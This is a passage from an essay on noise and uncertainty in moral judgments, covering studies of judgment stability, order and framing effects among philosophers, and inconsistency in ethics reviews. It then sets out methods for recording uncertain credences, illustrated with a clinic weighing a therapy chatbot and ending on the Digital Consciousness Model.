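Level noise comes from differences in how generous the reviewers are overall. B's average is 0.67 above the grand average of 4.33, and A's and C's are each 0.33 below it. The mean of the squared differences is 0.22. The rest is pattern noise, which comes from reviewers reacting differently to particular projects. For example, B prefers Project 2 to Project 3, while C rates Project 3 five points higher.

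The square root of 1.33 is about 1.15, so a single reviewer's rating typically differs from the panel's average by a little over a point. If a project needs a 5 to go ahead, Project 2 passes if B reviews it and fails if A or C does. Adjusting for B's generosity would not change this result, because level noise is only a sixth of the total.

Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. Kahneman and his co-authors count occasion noise as part of pattern noise. The grid can't show how large it is, because each reviewer rated each project only once. We can't tell whether C always dislikes projects of the second kind or was just in a bad mood.

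Variation in judgments counts as noise only if it is unwanted. Kahneman told Nesterak that nobody would want all film reviewers to be identical, and a public debate about AI may likewise benefit from people who weigh privacy and safety differently. But an applicant can reasonably object if her project is rejected only because a particular reviewer happened to assess it. It is harder to defend one person judging the same case differently at different times, unless she has learned something or reconsidered in the meantime.

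### The same person on different days

Occasion noise is difficult to measure because people who recognise a question tend to repeat their earlier answer. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tried to prevent this by hiding a few repeated questions among many others. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session they read descriptions of 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared repeatedly, with the patients and their characteristics in a different order.

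On the three easy pairs, nearly everyone chose the same patient, and people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, her answers to the same question on two occasions will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

One person's answers vary much less than the group's. Responses to one controversial pair of kidney patients split 53% to 47%, yet on average people gave their usual answer 86% of the time. So most of the disagreement about who should get the kidney came from lasting differences between people, and a smaller part came from occasion noise, the variation in a person's answers to the same question at different times.

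Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. These people departed from their usual answers between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some seemed to consider fewer characteristics over time, while others changed in no clear direction. A person who stops counting a patient's past crimes may have concluded that they are irrelevant, or she may just be tired. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone don't reveal which.

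Forced choices can also make people look less consistent than they are. If someone's credence that Patient A should get the kidney falls from 0.52 to 0.48, she changes her answer even though her view has barely changed.

### Philosophers and the trolley problem

The kidney studies used participants recruited through survey companies. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have tested whether trained philosophers are more consistent, using the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In a version called Switch, someone can divert the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path.

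Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of cases like these in different orders. Other pairs involved moral luck, such as a drunk driver who kills someone and one who gets home safely, or contrasted doing harm with allowing it. Order affected all three groups about equally. Of the philosophers who read Push before Switch, 73% rated the two as morally equivalent, compared with 54% of those who read Switch first.

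The order also seemed to affect their principles. Afterwards, 62% of the philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. The doctrine says roughly that harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect.

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to create the conditions in which expertise was most likely to reduce bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Everyone read Switch and either Push or a new case, Drop, in which a lever drops the victim through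 a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. They rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

| Case | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The neutral point was 4, so the average rating of flipping the switch changed from slightly good to slightly bad when people had just read about a worse way of saving five lives. The share who rated Push and Switch equally was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the shares were 46% and 70%. The order was random, so at least a fifth of respondents would presumably have given a different answer about whether the two cases were equivalent if they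 had seen them in the other order.

These figures combine philosophers with everyone else, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no significant difference in how much order affected the two groups. Their sample was large enough that they would very probably have detected even a small difference. Order affected philosophers who were familiar with the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it or said they already had a stable opinion no less than it affected other philosophers. Changing the order raised the share who rated the cases equally from 26% to 56% among professors who specialised in ethics, and from 42% to 52% among the remaining philosophers. But the comparison included only 99 ethics specialists, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

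The instructions to reflect roughly doubled the time people took, from a median of 49 seconds to 98 on the first trolley case. They also changed people's verdicts. 39% of those told to reflect rated the two cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the cases affected both groups to a similar extent.

Wording had an even larger effect than order. Respondents read about a disaster, such as a disease that will kill 800 people if nobody acts, and chose between two programmes. Some read that the first programme is certain to save 200 people, and others that 600 will die under it, which is the same outcome. The second programme has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. In the first such case they read, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the description was about deaths and 32% when it was about lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of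 other academics. The philosophers' gap was slightly larger, but not significantly so. Again, neither reflection nor claimed expertise about framing reduced the effect.

One result from 2012 did not recur. Philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect was 59% after reading the cases in one order and 62% after the other. Their principles may therefore be steadier than their reactions to cases, but the evidence is mixed. After reading Drop, 32% of philosophers said it was morally better to cause such harm in a personal, face-to-face way than in a less personal one, compared with 22% after reading Push.

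### Were the philosophers being irrational?

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that most of these experiments record a judgment after each case. Someone who judges Switch more harshly after reading Push may have learned something from Push, which would not be irrational. They would call an order effect genuine only if it is measured after a person has read every case.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman think it unlikely that experts learned anything important from cases they already knew. They add that they measured support for the doctrine of double effect at the end, so the 2012 shift was genuine by Horne and Livengood's standard. But that shift did not recur in 2015, which weakens this part of their reply.

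Horne and Livengood also note that order affects perception, and nobody concludes that people should stop trusting their eyes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman agree that the importance of order effects depends on how large and common they are. In the cases they have tested, order typically shifted opinion by 10 to 20 percentage points, which seems large enough to matter for a close moral question.

Regina Rini finds the results puzzling for a different reason. If asked whether people must help the distant poor, Peter Singer would not have to work out a new answer, because he has defended one for decades. Philosophers who know the trolley problem should likewise remember their view of it. Rini suggests that those whose judgments shifted had no settled view. That would be harmless as long as they don't base theories on their reactions to such cases.

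In their 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether their opinions were stable, partly to test this suggestion. Those who said yes shifted as much as the rest. Rini answers that professionals may be reluctant to admit in a survey that their opinions are unstable. She would prefer to test philosophers who rely on these particular intuitions in their own work. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also doubt that the most specialised experts, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote a classic paper on the trolley problem, would be so easily swayed. However, they have found no level of expertise at which the effects disappear.

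People may also be judging consistently in the framing studies. David Mandel argues that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. It would then be reasonable to prefer the certain option in the first case and the gamble in the second. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that people's choices moved closer to an even split when they had just read a similar case with the opposite wording. If Mandel's explanation were right, the wording should have affected choices in the second case as much as in the first.

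According to *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), the order in which people read cases affects their judgment of an action only if they normally find it acceptable and have just read about one they find unacceptable. The 2015 results partly fit this, since judgments of Switch shifted much more than judgments of Push, although those for Push did shift a little.

Horvath and Wiegmann found evidence more favourable to philosophers in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, which tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five known biases. In one scenario, Carl can lure a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that luring the shark will result in the swimmers being saved, and others read that it will result in the fisherman being killed. The wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. However, the wording of disaster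 cases like the one Schwitzgebel and Cushman used still affected philosophers.

Across all five scenarios, the effect was smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that the shark result would also no longer be significant after a correction for testing several scenarios. They conclude that philosophers may have a real advantage in some cases, but that only experiments can show which ones.

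Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) reported that philosophers judge an action differently depending on whether they imagine doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. Horvath and Wiegmann later found no such effect in either group.

### Ethics committees and conference reviewers

Research ethics committees judge real proposals, unlike the artificial trolley cases, and several researchers have sent the same proposal to more than one committee. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) submitted an identical application to 12 British committees whose members did not know it was a test. The trial would compare two common ways of feeding premature babies during blood transfusions, and would enrol babies unless their parents opted out. Nine committees approved the application and three rejected it. Two committees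 chosen at random from the 12 would have reached opposite decisions about 41% of the time.

All three rejections were about consent, and two of those committees thought opt-out consent was inappropriate for any randomised trial. This looks like a lasting difference of principle. It is still a problem for researchers, because approval may depend on which committee receives their project.

Research ethics committees vary even more in the reasons they give than in their decisions. In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analysed the minutes of 15 English committees that considered the same trial of Chinese herbal medicine. The committees raised 130 different themes, only eight of which came up in more than half of the meetings. Nine committees provisionally approved the trial and six rejected it, and the minutes did not make clear why. In a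 second exercise, 15 of 20 committees provisionally approved a study of sleeping boxes for newborn babies, and five rejected it.

These two exercises probably overstate the inconsistency. The committees knew they were taking part in a comparison and could not question the researchers, who might have resolved some of their concerns. Also, many of the themes were minor points about paperwork.

Ethics reviewers at AI conferences also disagree. In 2021, reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, could flag a paper for a separate ethics review, usually by two people. Figures in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) imply that in about 26% of the papers with two ethics reviews, one reviewer found an ethical issue and the other found none. If reviewers had found issues at random, at the same overall rate, they would have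 split on about half of the papers. So they agreed much more often than chance would predict, but a different reviewer could still easily have reached a different verdict.

The committees agreed less about which papers needed an ethics review at all. The conference sent 882 papers to two independent sets of committees. One set flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an average overlap of less than one paper.

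Some of this inconsistency came from confusion about the rules, not from unstable moral judgment. Reviewers flagged papers for poorly presented results, or for plagiarism, which the form wrongly listed as an ethics issue. The organisers made consistency their main objective the next year and updated the guidelines. Even so, 103 of the 419 papers flagged in the main track had no apparent ethical issue, according to Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*. They don't say how often ethics reviewers disagreed that year, so it is unclear whether the new guidelines made reviewers more consistent.

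Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, found that ethics requirements also vary among the four leading computer security conferences and change from year to year. One conference made an ethics section mandatory for 2025 and rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Some researchers interviewed for the study warned that stricter rules might lead authors to have a language model write the section instead of thinking about the ethics.

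### Can study make moral judgments steadier?

The order of the cases affected the philosophers as much as it affected other academics, even though many of the philosophers had already studied the trolley problem. This complicates the argument for waiting, which is that first judgments are unstable and people should therefore study a question before becoming confident. Study may not make their judgments more stable. If the result holds for AI ethics, someone who spends a year learning about therapy chatbots will know much more about what they do, but her view of what patients are owed may still depend on how the question was last put to her.

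Study may well help more than these experiments suggest. Participants considered an imaginary boxcar for a minute or two, whereas someone working on a real policy may spend months reading objections, talking to patients and defending her view to colleagues. None of the experiments tested that kind of study. Years of philosophical training did not help in these experiments, but that training was not aimed at the particular decision, and a survey records a quick reaction instead of a worked-out position.

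Studying a question can also make it easier, because facts can remove a trade-off. In the kidney experiments, people were very consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient and much less so when they had to make trade-offs. If good trials showed that a chatbot did nothing for depression, the clinic's manager would no longer have to weigh modest help for everyone against better help for a few, and her verdict would probably be steadier. If the trials showed a modest benefit, she would still face that trade-off, and her verdict might still be unstable.

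In that case, what she has learned justifies more confidence in her empirical premises than in her verdict. She could truthfully describe the same plan as giving an app to people who would otherwise get no help while they wait, or as leaving depressed people alone with a machine. If she approves of the plan under the first description but rejects it under the second, she has reason to be less confident in either verdict, however many trials she has read.

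## How can someone write down an uncertain view?

A clinic manager whose opinion of therapy chatbots changes with how the question is worded still has to tell her colleagues what she thinks. She can write a single line or build a small model, and the more work she puts in, the more her colleagues can check.

### A credence with reasons

The quickest way to express doubt is with a word like "probably", but people read such words differently. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. Their written report told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, use this case to argue for stating probabilities as numbers. "I am 60% confident that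 it is acceptable for the clinic to offer the chatbot" takes no longer to write and is much harder to misread.

A number is more useful with reasons. In a 2017 guide for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, Luke Muehlhauser advises writers to state how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it. The support might be a careful reading of studies they feel qualified to assess, a quick skim, an expert's opinion or just an intuition. In one of his reports, he wrote "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" before a claim about how well a sleep monitor works. The manager could likewise write that she read the London trial closely, skimmed the others, and has only an intuition that a clinic doesn't owe every patient a human therapist.

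She should also say what she believed before she started. Muehlhauser wrote in his report on consciousness that he already accepted its four main assumptions when he began. He became more convinced of them as he read, but said this might be confirmation bias. His readers therefore know not to treat those assumptions as findings.

If someone writes down only a single credence, her colleagues can't tell from it how easily new evidence would change it, or whether she is unsure about the facts or the values.

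### A range

The manager could write "between 0.4 and 0.8" instead. She then needs to say whether she means that her answer varies from day to day, that she expects further research to move it within those limits, or that her evidence doesn't support any particular number between them.

A range for a credence is also different from a range for a quantity. Muehlhauser once gave a 70% confidence interval of 10 to 120 years for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, and warned that the estimate was unstable. The true figure will fall inside or outside that interval, but a credence of "between 0.4 and 0.8" can't be checked against an outcome in this way.

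A writer can also give different numbers for different degrees of robustness. The Open Philanthropy Project put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". Readers can tell that the organisation might abandon the first figure fairly easily, but not the second.

A range alone doesn't show which part of it someone leans toward. Lyon (2017) treats a point and a range as two aspects of one vague credence, which suggests reporting both. The manager could write "about 0.6, though anything from 0.4 to 0.8 seems reasonable to me".

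### Separate credences for facts and values

Suppose one manager has a credence of 0.9 that the chatbot does patients more good than harm, and 0.5 that offering it is compatible with what the clinic owes them. Another manager has 0.5 for the first claim and 0.9 for the second. If the claims are independent and the verdict requires both to be true, each manager should have a credence of 0.45 in the verdict. But colleagues who saw only the 0.45 could not tell that the first manager should think harder about what the clinic owes its patients, while the second should look for a better trial.

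The two claims may not be independent, since what a clinic owes its patients could depend on how well the chatbot works. The simplest solution is to state how confident one would be in the normative claim if the empirical claim were true.

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) propose that difficulty predicting an action's consequences can lower the credence given to a moral theory when evaluating that action. They imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin. Many diabetics may need the insulin if a military blockade continues, but the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict whether it will. They would therefore give utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's well-being, less credence when the robot evaluates saving the insulin.

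That may be a sensible rule for a robot, especially as the credences here represent the shares of people who favour each theory. But a person who recorded her own view this way would be mixing doubt about whether a theory is right with doubt about what it recommends. Being bad at predicting consequences is no evidence that consequences don't matter, so she could become less confident about what utilitarianism recommends without lowering her credence in the theory.

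The manager may also need a credence for how a principle applies. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty about what people value from uncertainty about how an abstract principle applies to a concrete situation. She might be sure that a clinic must respect its patients' dignity but unsure whether a chatbot violates it.

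### What would change her mind?

Muehlhauser thinks readers also want to know what could change an author's mind. The manager might write that she would oppose the chatbot if a trial with at least 393 patients found no benefit, or if more than 3 users in 1,000 came to serious harm. She might add that, whatever the trials found, she would oppose it if she became convinced that a clinic owes every patient a human therapist. If that were the only thing that could change her mind, her colleagues would know not to expect more data to persuade her.

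If she writes the list before the results come in, she will find it harder to explain them away. She can also use it to check her current credence. Suppose she thinks a large trial is equally likely to find a benefit or not, and a benefit would raise her credence from 0.6 to 0.8. Then finding no benefit must lower it to 0.4, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If she says that a disappointing result would leave her at 0.6, her credence should already be 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the theorem that a precise credence must equal the average of the credences one might have after learning something, weighted by how likely each is.

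The list doesn't show how findings would combine. For example, she might accept slightly more harm than she expected, or slightly less benefit, but not both.

### A small numerical model

To see how the findings combine, she can put them into a formula. All the figures in this example are invented. For every 1,000 users of a mental-health chatbot,

net value = people helped − (people seriously harmed × the weight of one harm).

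The weight is the number of people the chatbot would have to help to make up for seriously harming one. The numbers of people it helps and harms are empirical, while the weight is normative.

| | Helped | Harmed | Weight | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 100 | 2 | 30 | +40 |
| More people harmed | 100 | 5 | 30 | −50 |
| Each harm counts for more | 100 | 2 | 100 | −100 |
| Fewer people helped | 60 | 2 | 30 | 0 |

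This is a sensitivity analysis, since each row after the first changes only one input. Raising the number harmed from 2 to 5 makes the result negative. Which number to use is an empirical question, because a large enough study could show which is closer to the truth. Raising the weight from 30 to 100 also makes the result negative, but which weight to use is a normative question, so two people could agree about every trial and still disagree about whether the net value is +40 or −100.

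The manager can also work out how far each input can change before the result turns negative. With a weight of 30, the chatbot does more good than harm as long as it seriously harms fewer than about 3.3 people in 1,000. If it harms 2, it does more good than harm as long as the weight is below 50. If she is sure that the chatbot helps at least 60 people, the result can't be negative unless one of the other inputs changes.

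Changing one input at a time can miss such combinations. The net value is still +10 with 3 people harmed and still +20 with a weight of 40, but it is −20 if both change.

A Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by varying all the inputs at once. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the manager allows 60 to 140 people helped, 1 to 5 harmed and a weight of 10 to 100, with every value in each range equally likely. The net value is then positive in about 33% of runs.

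She can report a separate figure for each weight. If she fixes the weight at 10, the chatbot does more good than harm in every run. At 30 it does so in 58% of runs, and at 100 in only 2% or 3%. These figures are more useful to a colleague who has her own view of how bad the harms are than a single credence of 0.33 that the chatbot does more good than harm, which combines uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the weight.

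The 33% also depends on the assumption that every weight from 10 to 100 is equally likely. The manager could instead make a weight between 10 and 20 as likely as one between 50 and 100, which is just as natural because each of those ranges covers a doubling. The share of positive runs then rises to about 55%, although she has learned nothing new about chatbots or ethics.

The formula also treats all serious harms as equally bad and leaves out the view that patients are entitled to a human therapist even if the chatbot helps them. Someone who thinks no amount of modest help could justify a single death can't give a weight at all. People using larger models, such as the Digital Consciousness Model, also have to decide which considerations to include before they calculate anything.

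### Is it worth finding out more?

The manager can use the same model to estimate the value of information, which is how much better she can expect her decision to be if she learns something first. Suppose she settles on a weight of 30 and has 60% credence that the chatbot harms 2 people in 1,000 and 40% that it harms 5. Deploying it now has an expected value of 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × (−50) = +4. Not deploying it is worth 0, so she should deploy it, though the margin is small.

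If she could learn the harm rate first, she would deploy the chatbot only if the rate was 2, and her expected value would be 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24. The information is therefore worth 24 − 4 = 20, or as much as helping 20 more people per 1,000 users, because it lets her avoid a 40% chance of losing 50.

A real study would still leave her uncertain about the rate. Suppose the trial had 46 people, about as many as finished the London one. If the true rate is 2 in 1,000, there is a 91% chance that nobody is seriously harmed. If it is 5 in 1,000, the chance is 79%. Seeing no serious harm would therefore hardly change her mind. If she deployed the chatbot after a trial without serious harm and dropped it otherwise, her expected value would be about 6. The small trial is therefore worth only about 2, a tenth of what full knowledge would be worth.

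The choice between the two harm rates can change her decision only if her weight is between 20 and 50. At a weight of 10, the net value is +80 with 2 people harmed and +50 with 5, so she should deploy the chatbot either way. At a weight of 100, it is −100 or −400, so she should not deploy it. Someone whose weight is below 20 or above 50 could reasonably skip the study, even if she has no idea which rate is correct.

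She could do the same calculation for the weight. But she can't learn from any trial how much one harm should count, so the result would show only how much it matters to get the weight right.

### Measuring one's own noise

She can, however, find out how steady her weight is by adapting a method from *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022). In that study, 288 people rated whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas, on a scale from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not). Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make participants less likely to remember the cases.

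On average, 49% of the ratings changed, typically by about two points. About half of these changes were only in strength, and some ratings moved onto or off the midpoint, but 14% of all ratings crossed it. That share was 8% for a dilemma about transplants and 20% for the least stable dilemma.

Studies like this often report a correlation between the two sets of answers, which was 0.66 here. *Moral expansiveness short form* reports a similar figure, 0.61, for 307 people who answered a questionnaire on how widely they extend moral concern and retook it five weeks later. But a correlation describes a group, and it could be perfect even if everyone had become harsher by the same amount. One person can't use it to judge how much to trust her own answer.

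To measure her own noise, the manager can write down a credence, then judge the case again some weeks later without looking at her first answer. She should reword the case and mix it with others in a different order. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong kept each person's order the same, so they could not detect the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers. She should also note anything relevant she learned in between, because changing her mind for a good reason isn't noise.

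Suppose her answers over three months are 0.70, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.65. She could report "0.6 on average, with four answers between 0.45 and 0.70". If she answered 0.45 when the case described patients as alone with a machine, she should mention that too, since the wording may have lowered her answer. Four answers give only a rough idea of the spread, but reporting them is better than reporting only the first.

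The same test works for inputs to the model. If she gives one serious harm a weight of 20 in March, 30 in April and 60 in May, the net value of helping 100 people and harming 2 falls from +60 to +40 to −20. Her recommendation would then depend on when someone asked her.

This procedure measures only how much one person's answers vary, which is one component of noise. It also can't detect bias, because someone can give the same wrong answer every time.

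### Calibration

For factual claims, a person can test her credences against what happens. She is well calibrated if her stated credences match how often the claims turn out true. If she gives a credence of 0.7 to each of many claims, about 70% of them should be true.

Checking calibration takes a lot of claims. If a person is perfectly calibrated and makes 20 claims with credence 0.7, she should expect 14 to be true, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unsurprising. Someone whose claims are true only 60% of the time could easily get 14 as well. Credences can also be well calibrated without being useful. A person who says 0.5 about every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict the tosses.

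Measuring calibration, like scoring a forecasting tournament, requires claims with checkable answers, and moral claims rarely have them. Even with a hundred claims about what clinics owe their patients, the manager couldn't count how many were true. Muehlhauser faced a similar problem when he published probabilities that cows, chickens and other animals are conscious. He warned readers that he had little reason to think these judgments were well calibrated.

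As a partial substitute, she can practise on her empirical premises, for example by predicting how many users will drop out or whether a trial will find a benefit. She can also predict what she will think in a year, or how a survey of ethicists will turn out. These last two predictions can be checked, but they test how well she forecasts opinions, which could be mistaken. A good record of predicting trial results is a much stronger reason to trust her on the next trial than on what the clinic owes its patients.

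### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Critics may say that a moral credence of 0.6 is falsely precise because it presents a feeling as a measurement. Intelligence analysts make the same objection about world politics. Friedman and colleagues quote a question from a leading textbook about what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find that silly, and Clifton thinks this shows that they already accept some imprecision.

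Friedman and colleagues tested the objection on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made about 380 political and economic questions. They rounded the forecasts to imitate vaguer language and measured how much less accurate they became. When they allowed only two values, as if forecasters could say just "likely" or "unlikely", the average error score rose by 31%. With three values, like low, medium and high confidence, it rose by 12%. With seven, it rose by only 1% or 2%.

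The best forecasters lost far more accuracy when their forecasts were rounded to three values. The average error score of the top 2% more than tripled, partly because their scores were so low to begin with. If someone gives 0.95 to an event that happens, her squared error is 0.0025, but if an editor rounds her forecast to 0.83, it is about 0.028, eleven times as large. Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision can be real, but that using vague scales throws away the judgments of the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters.

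The study supports using numbers, but not very precise ones. About three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of 5%, and for most people, rounding forecasts into seven categories was nearly as accurate as using exact percentages. Every question had an answer that could be checked, on average within 76 days. The results therefore show that vague words can lose information about events like elections, but they don't show that people have such information about moral claims.

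The best reply for moral credences is more modest. By writing 0.6, the manager says that she thinks the claim is somewhat more likely true than false, and a colleague who thinks 0.9 can see that they disagree. She can avoid suggesting more than this by rounding to the nearest tenth and reporting her spread. As one of Clifton's readers notes, extra digits imply that a credence is very stable. That is why the friend's forecast sounds silly, even though it is almost exactly as accurate as 0.5.

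### Should the credence itself be a range?

Some philosophers think even a rounded number can be too precise. The manager's evidence may not support any single number, so they think she should have an imprecise credence, such as everything from 0.3 to 0.8. Philosophers usually model an imprecise credence as a set of probability functions, which they compare to the members of a committee. The manager counts as thinking the claim more likely than not only if every member does.

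One argument for writing down a range of credences instead of a single number compares two coins. Someone has tossed the first a hundred times and seen about fifty heads. She has never seen the second tossed, and it could be biased in either direction to any degree. A precise credence of 0.5 in heads looks reasonable for both, although she knows far more about the first. The philosopher James Joyce would give the first coin 0.5 and the second the whole range from 0 to 1.

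In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No number seems right for the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and being able to think faster wouldn't help. Elga goes on to argue against imprecise credences, but their defenders often use his example.

*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) applies the idea to whether pausing AI development would make a catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety researchers and governments more time, but it might also let less careful developers catch up. Suppose someone can't say which effect is likely to be larger, and then learns that the number of people who have signed an open letter for a pause has risen from 34,000 to 40,000. If her credence that a pause would help had been exactly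 0.5, this small piece of evidence should make her lean in favour. DiGiovanni thinks she may reasonably still have no view, in which case her earlier attitude was not a credence of 0.5.

Defenders of precise credences can explain the two coins differently. If every bias is equally likely at the start, seeing one head raises the credence that the unfamiliar coin will land heads next from 0.5 to 0.67. For a coin that has landed heads in exactly 50 of 100 tosses, one more head raises it only to 0.505. So the manager could keep a single number and say how much new evidence would change it. But this doesn't justify many people's preference for betting on the familiar coin, because both bets have the same expected value.

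Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, objects that ranges are as arbitrary as single numbers. If no evidence could favour 0.44 over 0.45, it is hard to see how any could favour a range ending at 0.8 over one ending at 0.80001. She suggests having a precise credence while being uncertain which credence the evidence supports. DiGiovanni admits that the endpoints are arbitrary but replies that a range is still less arbitrary than a point. That reply seems right about the manager's belief but less important for her report, since her colleagues would learn much the same from "0.3 to 0.8" as from "0.6, but I'm unsure that my evidence supports exactly that".

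Elga's own objection is about decisions. Suppose someone has a credence in rain of 0.1 to 0.8. She gets the chance to make two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5. A person with a precise credence will always take at least one, because A is worth taking below 0.6 and B is worth taking above 0.4. But if a person's credence is the range from 0.1 to 0.8, which includes both points, each bet looks optional and she may turn down both. Elga thinks turning down both is irrational. She could avoid it by betting according to the midpoint of her range, 0.45, but then her evidence would determine exact betting odds, which defenders of ranges wanted to deny.

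In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers have found decision rules that forbid turning down both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this. But those rules have odd consequences in other cases. The encyclopedia adds that the lack of a good rule wouldn't show that the evidence supports a precise number.

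Someone who starts with the full range from 0 to 1 may never narrow it, however much ordinary evidence she sees, because the committee members at 0 and 1 stay where they are. This makes "I have no idea, it could be anything" a poor starting point for research.

New information can even widen a range. Suppose a friend writes a claim you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. She paints over the coin's markings so you can't tell heads from tails, then tosses it. Before you look, your credence in heads is 0.5. If the claim lands face up, the coin has landed heads only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads must now match your credence in the claim, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the denial lands face up, you end up with the same range. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, roughly, people with precise credences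 can expect to benefit from free information. Cases like this one cast doubt on whether that also holds for people with ranges.

A range of credences matters to the manager's decision only if the decision would change somewhere within that range. At a weight of 30, deploying the chatbot has a positive expected value if her credence that it harms 5 people in 1,000, rather than 2, is below about 0.44. If her range is 0.2 to 0.4, the expected value is between +22 and +4, so she can deploy the chatbot without choosing an exact credence. If her range is 0.3 to 0.6, the expected value is between +13 and −14, and she should tell her colleagues that her evidence doesn't settle whether to deploy it.

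## What does a full model of a contested question look like?

A model of whether AI systems are conscious needs many more inputs than the three in the clinic manager's formula, because people disagree about both what consciousness is and what the systems can do. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built one of the most detailed such models, the Digital Consciousness Model. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) applied it to the language models of 2024, and to humans, chickens and ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist.

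A system counts as conscious here if it has subjective experience. The model contains no normative premises, so it doesn't estimate how much a conscious AI would matter or what anyone would owe it.

A simpler method is to list barriers, which are features that might be necessary for consciousness and that AI might lack. Someone with a credence of 0.25 that consciousness requires biology should give AI consciousness at most 0.75. Four independent barriers of that size would lower the maximum to 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32. Rethink Priorities objects that this method ignores evidence for AI consciousness, features that matter without being necessary, and correlations between the barriers. Correlations also made it risky to multiply the probabilities of the premises about court risk scores.

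### From indicators to perspectives

The model has four layers:

- 206 indicators are specific properties, such as having receptors that detect damage or being able to solve multi-step puzzles.
- 70 subfeatures group related indicators, so that twenty tests of grammar can't outweigh two tests of meaning.
- 20 features are general properties, such as attention, intelligence and having a body.
- 13 perspectives specify which features are evidence of consciousness, and how strong that evidence is.

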